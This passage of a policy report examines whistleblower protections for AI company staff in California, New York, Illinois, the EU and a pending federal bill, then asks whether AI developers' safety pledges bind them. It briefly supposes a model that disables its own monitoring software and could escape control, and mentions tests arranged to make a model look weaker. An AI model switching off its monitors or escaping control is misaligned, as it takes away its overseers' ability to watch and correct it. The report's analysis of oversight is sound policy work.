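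SB 53 also expands what employees can report under section 1102.5. It forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Breaking either rule violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, including an engineer who isn't a covered employee under SB 53. Employees can therefore safely report more when their company publishes a detailed framework.

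### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section like California's. This omission matters less because New York Labor Law section 740 already protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct causing it is legal. In most cases they must first make a good-faith effort to tell the employer.

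Illinois also has a frontier law, but its general whistleblower statute already covers dangers that break no law. LawAI notes that this statute protects employees in any industry who report what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger from their employer's activity. The danger doesn't have to involve 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. An AI researcher in Chicago is therefore protected when reporting a wider range of dangers than one in San Francisco, though far fewer frontier researchers work in Chicago.

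Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It does not protect reports of danger as such, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including loss of control, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. This duty is easiest to apply once a company has put a model on the European market. It is much less clear whether the duty covers a model that an American company uses only internally.

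The directive protects employees, job applicants, shareholders, the self-employed and people who work for contractors and suppliers. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, a court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. People may also go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent.

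In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office launched an online tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. For the first eight months, people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act did not yet have the full protection of the EU's Whistleblower Directive. People living in California might still not have it, because the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries.

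Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Since 1999, British law has protected workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. It can also protect a disclosure to the press if the matter is exceptionally serious and the disclosure is reasonable.

### What a confidentiality agreement can still do

American law generally lets adults give up their rights by contract, so OpenAI could ask departing staff to agree not to criticise it. Courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce such contracts against genuine whistleblowers. But LawAI points out that the outcome is hard to predict, and that the threat of a lawsuit can silence someone who would have won.

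Some laws now override these contracts. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making any contract that prevents a covered employee from giving a protected warning or making a report under section 1102.5. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people who try to tell the SEC about possible violations of securities law. Lawyers for OpenAI staff relied on that kind of rule in a 2024 complaint to the SEC.

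These laws prevent agreements from blocking reports through certain official channels, but the rest of an agreement can still apply. A confidentiality agreement can still stop an employee from giving documents to a journalist. A non-disparagement agreement can stop a former employee from publicly criticising a company, even if the criticism uses only well-known facts.

Disclosing trade secrets can also lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge, even for an employee who never signed a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 may therefore protect the job of an employee who gives officials technical details about a danger that breaks no law, but the employee could still face a trade secrets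 claim.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 as S.1792, with three Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. The House version is H.R.3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies in every state, whatever their job. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that, like other whistleblower laws, it would require them to act in good faith but not to prove a violation.

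Reports of three kinds of problem would qualify. The first is a violation of federal law connected with AI. The second is a security weakness that could let a foreign power or someone else steal a company's AI technology. The third is a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. In cases under the Act, courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. The harm described in a warning about a planned training run might be severe enough, but its likelihood and timing could be hard to establish because experts disagree about both. Bullock and Arnold think reports about "highly speculative future harms" probably wouldn't qualify. An employee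 who has seen a model disable its own monitoring would have a much stronger case than one who thinks the next model might do so.

Some of the bill's supporters worry about its wording on an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say no comparable federal statute has this wording. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that the company could claim almost any response was appropriate. They propose deleting the wording. They work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative and another non-profit, both of which want the bill enacted.

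Under the bill, employees could report to managers, federal regulators and law enforcement, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress. Their rights under the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract", and companies couldn't use arbitration clauses to keep cases out of court. Employees who proved retaliation could get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employees would normally have six years to file a claim.

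Gitau and colleagues suggest heavier penalties, with fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Under their proposal, managers who knowingly retaliated could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a serious public danger. The bill also lacks rewards, unlike the SEC programme, which Bullock and Arnold say had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. We therefore can't learn much about this bill from the evidence that rewards deter accounting fraud.

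Few people have argued publicly against the bill, and in mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold knew of no substantial resistance from industry. The most serious objection is that whistleblowers could reveal secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could steal a rival's methods by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. The bill avoids most of this risk by protecting only reports to managers and officials.

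A company might also react by telling fewer employees about its most sensitive work, which would leave fewer people able to notice a danger. Anti-retaliation laws cannot easily prevent this. No one knows how often companies would do it, and they already have commercial reasons to limit access.

The bill has not come close to passing. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Chuck Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's legislative tracker, *S. 1792*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Twenty-two groups wrote to urge the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to get it through by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*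 (2026). That procedure is quick, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about a different bill.

Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. The Senate passed another of his whistleblower bills in 2026, for people who work for federal contractors, according to remarks published by Capitol Releases (2026). So the pending bill may be held up more because it concerns AI than because it protects whistleblowers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

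Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that bills lapse when a Congress ends, and that the next one convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. Unless the bill passes before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety rules for the most capable models and could affect the protection that Californians already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it replaced the whole of SB 53, covered employees could lose their right to report dangers that break no law. That now looks less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico*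 report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the bill itself.

### Three people who know about the same model

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco finds that its new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Managers decide to let the model do the company's AI research anyway. The safety framework allows this, and the company has told no lies, so it has probably broken no American law. Three people know about the decision and think the model could escape control and kill many people.

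Ruth, a safety researcher at the company, tells California's Attorney General. So does Owen, who works for a testing firm the company has hired. Marta, an engineer who maintains the company's computers, tells a newspaper. The table shows whether each law would protect them from retaliation by the company. The last column assumes that all three work in the EU and have reason to think the company has breached the AI Act, and that Ruth and Owen report to the EU's AI Office instead of the Attorney General.

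| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, safety researcher | No, because she reports no violation | Yes | Only if she reports to a federal official or a manager | Yes |
| Owen, outside evaluator | No | No, because he isn't the developer's employee | Probably not | Yes |
| Marta, engineer | No | No | No | Only if official channels failed or the danger was imminent |

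Ruth's legal protection depends heavily on whom she tells. SB 53 covers reports to the state Attorney General, but the federal bill doesn't list state officials, and Gitau and colleagues want to add them. None of the American laws in the table would protect her if she described the problem to a researcher at an outside safety organisation. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were in dispute with the company over such conversations.

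Owen may know as much as Ruth, because evaluators can see whether a company reports test results selectively or arranges a test so that a model looks weaker than it is. The developer doesn't employ Owen, but it can punish him by cancelling his firm's contract or asking the firm to take him off the project. The federal bill covers independent contractors, but Gitau and colleagues think a plain reading leaves out contractors' employees. They would extend it to anyone a developer has given access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

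Congress has fixed this sort of gap before. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered contractors' employees.

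Marta has the least protection, and she could also be sued for breach of contract and disclosing trade secrets. Gitau and colleagues would let people go public if official channels had failed or were clearly useless, or if they reasonably believed a serious danger was imminent. They concede that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Such a rule would help when officials ignore a warning like Ruth's, but it would also risk the unilateralist's curse, because each employee could decide alone that a danger was imminent.

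### Company policies

Most people with a concern raise it inside the company first, so the company's own rules often matter before any statute does. A good policy tells staff whom to approach, whether they can report dangers that break no law, who investigates, and what happens if the complaint is about a senior executive. If the policy is public, outsiders can criticise it and employees can read it without leaving a trace on the company's network.

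When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so after the scandal over its exit contracts. Others may have followed since. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish their internal policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative was still campaigning for companies to publish them in July 2026.

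### After the dismissal

Anti-retaliation laws mostly work by compensating people after they have been punished. That may not be enough for AI staff, who receive much of their pay in shares. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay would come to between $480,000 and $624,000 for each year out of work, which is roughly what the engineer would have earned anyway. Courts disagree about whether to count shares that an employee has not yet earned, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include them explicitly.

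Whistleblowers on work visas have more to lose. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, and a lawsuit takes far longer. Gitau and colleagues propose letting visa holders stay and work while their complaints are pending. They also want courts to be able to order a company to keep a whistleblower employed during the case. Under SB 53, covered employees can already ask a court for a temporary order.

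Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, employees must also show that their warning was probably a contributing factor in their dismissal. SB 53 then requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That standard is demanding, but the company holds most of the records, and almost every employee has broken some document-handling rule that it could cite. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of the safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she opposed letting ChatGPT write erotica. Outsiders have little way to tell whether the company's stated reason was the real one.

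Another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill. An employer can still rebut the presumption or avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed. For example, the presumption would not cover an employee who reports a danger on 1 June and is fired on 1 September, 92 days later.

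A report may change nothing even if nobody punishes the employee who made it, because the official who receives it has to understand it and have the power to act. Workplace safety inspectors have rules to enforce when they get a tip, but no American agency has equivalent rules for training runs. LawAI recommended a designated federal office or hotline that could handle secret technical material, but the bill doesn't create one.

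California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer. A company that earns billions could easily afford that to stay on schedule, and SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to halt a training run that complies with it. The EU's AI Office has more authority, because since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Even then, a company could keep using the model internally elsewhere.

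State officials can also ask a court to intervene under more general laws. California has sued OpenAI for an injunction, and Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. An insider's documents could be important evidence in these cases, since a judge would want proof of the danger before ordering a company to stop.

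## What makes a safety pledge binding?

A pledge binds a company if, when the time comes to act, breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Few AI safety pledges meet this condition. The companies that make them usually judge for themselves whether a model has become too dangerous, keep the right to change the terms, and face no agreed penalty for breaking the pledge. Voluntary promises have worked in some other fields, but under conditions that AI developers only partly share.

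### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a company sincerely promises to stop training if a model becomes dangerous. It gives up almost nothing by making the promise, because no such model exists yet. When one does exist, it is probably the most valuable thing the company owns, and rivals may be close behind. The danger tends to appear when the company has much to lose by stopping, since the model's capability makes it both dangerous and valuable.

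In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its 11-day pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly made such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Stopping for good would cost far more. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Anthropic was worth about $800 billion in April 2026, on a par with OpenAI. OpenAI made its best-known promise to stand aside in 2018, when it was a small non-profit and did not yet sell a chatbot.

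Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Cheap talk can be useful between people who want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road only have to signal which side they will take, because neither gains by lying. In a race, a developer that pledges to stop gains if its rivals believe the pledge and ease off, so they have good reason to doubt it.

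Reputation can help bind a company to its pledge, because a company that breaks its word may lose staff, customers or the goodwill of officials. This works only if somebody notices the breach and the company expects to need those people's trust later. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead may not expect to need anyone's trust. Reputation is therefore likely to be the weakest constraint in the situation feared by people who believe the first very capable AI will determine what comes next.

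A company can also impose a penalty on itself in advance, but this binds the company only if it can't cancel the penalty. It could deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke its promise, or give an outsider a legal right to stop it. OpenAI tried a milder measure that reduced the reward for recklessness instead of punishing it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it had capped its shareholders' returns so that they wouldn't have an incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

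### Four promises compared

Whether a pledge is binding depends on its trigger, the action the company promises, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, any escape clauses, and the penalty for breaking it. Four documents show how much these terms can vary.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In May 2024, 16 companies signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. This report compares OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with Google DeepMind's equivalent, the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

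| | OpenAI Charter | Seoul commitments | OpenAI framework | Google DeepMind framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful rival is close to AGI | Risks stay above the company's thresholds despite safeguards | A model reaches High or Critical capability | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Action | Stop competing and help the rival | Don't develop or deploy the model | High: no deployment without adequate safeguards. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until a review accepts the safety case |
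| Who judges | Nobody named | The company | OpenAI's leadership | A governance body inside Google |
| Escape clause | Details left to "case-by-case agreements" | Approaches "may evolve" if the company explains why | Safeguards may fall if a rival goes ahead with weaker ones | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Penalty | None | None | Unspecified "corrective action" inside the company | None |

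The trigger in OpenAI's Charter requires a forecast, which would typically be that a rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, so OpenAI could sincerely put the chance at 40% while the rival put it at 60%. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter contains no test for either.

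The Preparedness Framework has more concrete triggers. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can use software tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level. So a trigger can be clear enough that the developer that wrote it later admits its own model has crossed it.

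OpenAI's trigger for AI that improves itself could come too late. One sign of Critical capability in this area is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, its models would have been speeding up work on their successors for months. The other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, might appear sooner.

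Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". A company can therefore keep its promise by setting the thresholds high.

The promised actions would also affect the race differently. Under the Charter, one competitor would drop out but give its staff and computers to the leader, so AGI might arrive sooner. The argument for it is that a leader with no close rival can take more precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The Seoul promise is the most restrictive as written, because a company that doesn't develop a model can't use it internally either.

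OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model also covers more than release. But it lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines. In September 2026, Altman said that developers' older frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to safe development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company was still writing the rules to put this into practice.

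### Who decides, and who can change the terms

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible but gives the decision to someone under heavy commercial pressure to continue.

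The standard they apply is also vague. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't specify how low the remaining risk must be. One manager might accept a 1% chance of such harm and another only one in a million, and both could claim to have followed the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published after the 2025 revision, concluded that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

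In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can look for failures that OpenAI has missed and publish reports. That makes a breach more likely to be discovered, but under the Preparedness Framework the company's leaders still decide whether to go ahead.

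OpenAI's escape clause lets it lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than a simple right to follow a rival. OpenAI couldn't invoke the clause on a rumour, and the public announcement would expose it to criticism. Still, the clause links its safeguards to those of the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases a comparable model at 3. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to 4. A third company with the same clause could have stayed at 8 when only one competitor had lowered its standards, but now it can cite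 two.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The company argues that some precautions do little good unless everyone adopts them, so its own adoption may depend on what others do. This argument is reasonable when every developer has the same dangerous capability, because one company then gains little by restricting access to its own model. It is less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each company that prevents an escape removes one possible source of disaster.

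A company can also escape a pledge by rewriting it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The company said it was making its practices stricter, and a framework that could never change would soon be out of date. But a pledge offers little protection if the company can revise it just before it would apply. Anthropic also rewrote its framework in February 2026.

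It is unclear whether the Charter's promise still holds. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but Altman (2026) didn't repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a prediction that specifies no trigger and promises no action. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to restraint.

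### When the law supplies the penalty

None of the four documents includes a fine or gives anyone outside the company a right to enforce it. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, when a reporter asked the British government in 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

SB 53 now lets California seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, but a company has some choice over which promises it puts in that framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, and designated it as its framework under the California law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices "that go beyond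 current legal requirements".

Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore carry no penalty under SB 53, unless OpenAI also makes a false statement about it. OpenAI may simply have wanted one document that matched the legal requirements. But any law that enforces promises gives companies a reason to promise less, unless it also sets a minimum they must promise.

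### A model in which developers choose whether to pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of a race in which developers may promise to work safely and face a penalty if they break the promise. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this one lets developers respond to one another's promises.

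Two developers compete for a prize, B, which takes about W steps to reach. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost, c, at each step. An unsafe one moves faster, at speed s, and pays nothing, but with probability p_r a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. The two also share a small income, b, at each step in proportion to their speed. In the paper's main example, B is 10,000, W is 100, c is 1, s is 1.5 and b is 4.

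If both developers are safe, each expects half the prize, or 50 per step, plus 2 in income, minus the cost of 1, for a total of 51. If only one is safe, the unsafe one takes the whole prize and reaches it sooner, so the prize is worth 150 per step, and its income is 2.4. With a 60% risk of disaster, it expects 0.4 × 152.4, or about 61. The table gives the first developer's payoff in each case.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
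|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each gets a payoff of 31, compared with 51 if both are safe. Han and colleagues find this conflict when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, assuming unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Above that range, developers choose safety without any agreement, and below it, they are better off if both take the risk.

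Before each race, the developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. They follow one of five strategies:

- Enforcers pledge, work safely with anyone else who pledges, and punish a partner who cheats. With anyone who refuses to pledge, they are unsafe.
- Free-riders do the same but leave the punishing to others.
- Cheats pledge and are unsafe anyway.
- Open risk-takers refuse to pledge and are unsafe.
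- Independent safe developers refuse to pledge but are always safe.

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. Open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, and enforcers dominated in the lower part of the risk range where developers face a conflict. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without pledging. In the conflict range, voluntary pledges usually led to less unsafe behaviour than punishment without pledges, especially when punishing was expensive.

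The pledge works because refusing it brings no advantage. Two enforcers who meet earn about 51 each, less the small cost of making the agreement. When an enforcer meets an open risk-taker, the enforcer acts unsafely too, and both earn 31. If enforcers stayed safe with everyone, the risk-taker would earn 61 and others would copy it.

This model needs an escape clause to protect careful developers from exploitation, but the clause also means that a single refusal is enough to make both developers in a pair unsafe. That may be acceptable if the aim is to make safe behaviour more common, but it is a serious weakness if the aim is to ensure that nobody ever builds an unfriendly AI.

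Han and colleagues also present voluntary pledges as a way to avoid over-regulation. Punishing all unsafe work discourages some risk-taking that would benefit developers, while punishing only those who break a pledge does not. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that in a disaster the reckless developer loses its winnings and nobody else is hurt. An unfriendly AI could kill people who had no part in the race, so a risk that looks worthwhile to two developers could be terrible for everyone else.

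### How often would cheats have to be caught?

The penalty in the model reduces a cheat's speed. In the main example, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer, and is therefore very likely to lose. When Han and colleagues had an outside institution take away only 0.5, the cheat was still as fast as a safe developer and saved the cost of precautions. Pledges then prevented less unsafe behaviour. Some cheats also survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), a review of related models, similarly reports that people who propose agreements can get rid of fake partners if the agreed compensation is high enough.

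In the model, the honest partner or the institution always discovers a breach. This is its most generous assumption when applied to AI, because a company can train or use an AI system in secret.

Suppose a developer cheats while its partner is honest, and loses everything if anyone catches it. In a rough calculation with the same numbers, an honest developer gets a payoff of 51, so cheating is the better choice if the cheat's payoff, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is more than 51.

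| Risk of disaster | Payoff from cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91 | 44% |
| 50% | 76 | 33% |
| 60% | 61 | 16% |
| 70% | 46 | None |

About a third of corporate fraud comes to light, according to an estimate based on the collapse of Arthur Andersen. If broken AI pledges came to light equally often, the chance of being caught would deter a developer who put the risk at 60%, but not one who put it at 40%. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, so the most optimistic company needs the closest monitoring.

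Detection also doesn't deter cheating if the penalty is too small. At a 60% risk, cheating brings in 10 more than honesty, so a fine of 5 would leave a cheater ahead even if detection were certain. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation are far smaller still relative to a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Detecting violations of a pledge depends largely on insiders and outside evaluators, because rivals can rarely see a skipped test or a forbidden training run. If insiders are afraid to talk, the pledge becomes weaker.

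Disasters are also easier to recover from in the simulation than in a real race. The simulated developers interact repeatedly and learn from each other's results, so after a few disasters the rest can learn to be careful. A real race has only a few frontier developers, and they might not survive the first disaster to learn from it.

### The chemical industry's promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which from 1989 required the association's members to promise to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with the public. In the early years members reported on their own progress. The association could in theory expel a company that failed to comply, but it isn't known to have done so in that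 period.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government to track 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

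This doesn't prove that the programme made members worse, because companies that joined may have differed in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in a 2013 study, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. A worse polluter might have joined for the sake of its reputation and then felt less pressure to improve.

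In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its workers and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The companies seem to have kept their promise better where breaking it would have hurt them.

Like the early version of Responsible Care, AI pledges have no fixed penalties and rely heavily on companies' own reports. Developers probably have a strong interest in preventing embarrassing failures in their products. They have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, or one they think is unlikely. King and Lenox had government data on emissions from every large plant, including those of non-members, but there is no comparable public record of what AI companies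 do with their unreleased models.

### Nuclear operators who could punish one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. They feared that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the whole country. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how this shared fear made them accept intrusive inspections.

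Every year or two, a team that included staff from other companies examined each plant, and INPO then graded it. Chief executives learned at a closed annual meeting how their plants compared with others. An industry-owned insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. A company that ran a plant badly therefore paid more for insurance and lost the respect of its peers.

Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government's help. For years it had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but too little changed. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded that the industry's self-regulation depended on the NRC's power to close a plant.

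AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since an accident at one company can bring investigations of all of them. Outside evaluators can now examine AI developers' internal work, though their reviews are newer and cover much less than INPO's inspections did. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they could share safety lessons or shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no American regulator licenses their training runs.

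### The biologists' pause

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so the field's own leaders were asking for the delay.

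The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched the danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments. No one is known to have broken the pause, even though the letter had no legal force. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

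Several things made this promise easy to keep. It covered specific experiments that few laboratories could do, lasted about seven months, and let scientists continue with other work. A scientist who ignored it risked losing colleagues' respect and perhaps future funding. Nobody yet had a product to sell, and Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first company built on the technique, until 1976.

The incentives had changed by 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to copy the gene for rat insulin, which promised both fame and a lucrative drug. The team used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said they had misunderstood the rules, and they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The public learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it that September.

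Frontier AI developers are few, and many of their researchers know one another, conditions that also helped the biologists in 1974. But the developers have products on sale, investors to repay and no agreed date for ending a pause. Their position is closer to that of the insulin team, which broke a rule that a funding agency already backed.

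## Have AI developers kept their safety pledges?

As far as outsiders can tell, AI developers have kept many of their promises to test models and report what they find. They have been worse at keeping pledges of restraint. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 when its policy required it to, but in 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. In several smaller disputes, companies interpreted their own rules in a way that let a release go ahead.

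### What companies told the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models in search of flaws, to share information about dangers with governments and one another, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. None covers whether a company held back a dangerous model. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

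The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The average is slightly inflated because four of the points were for labelling AI-generated sound and images, and eight companies earned them by default because they made no models that produce either. Without those points, the average would be about 50%.

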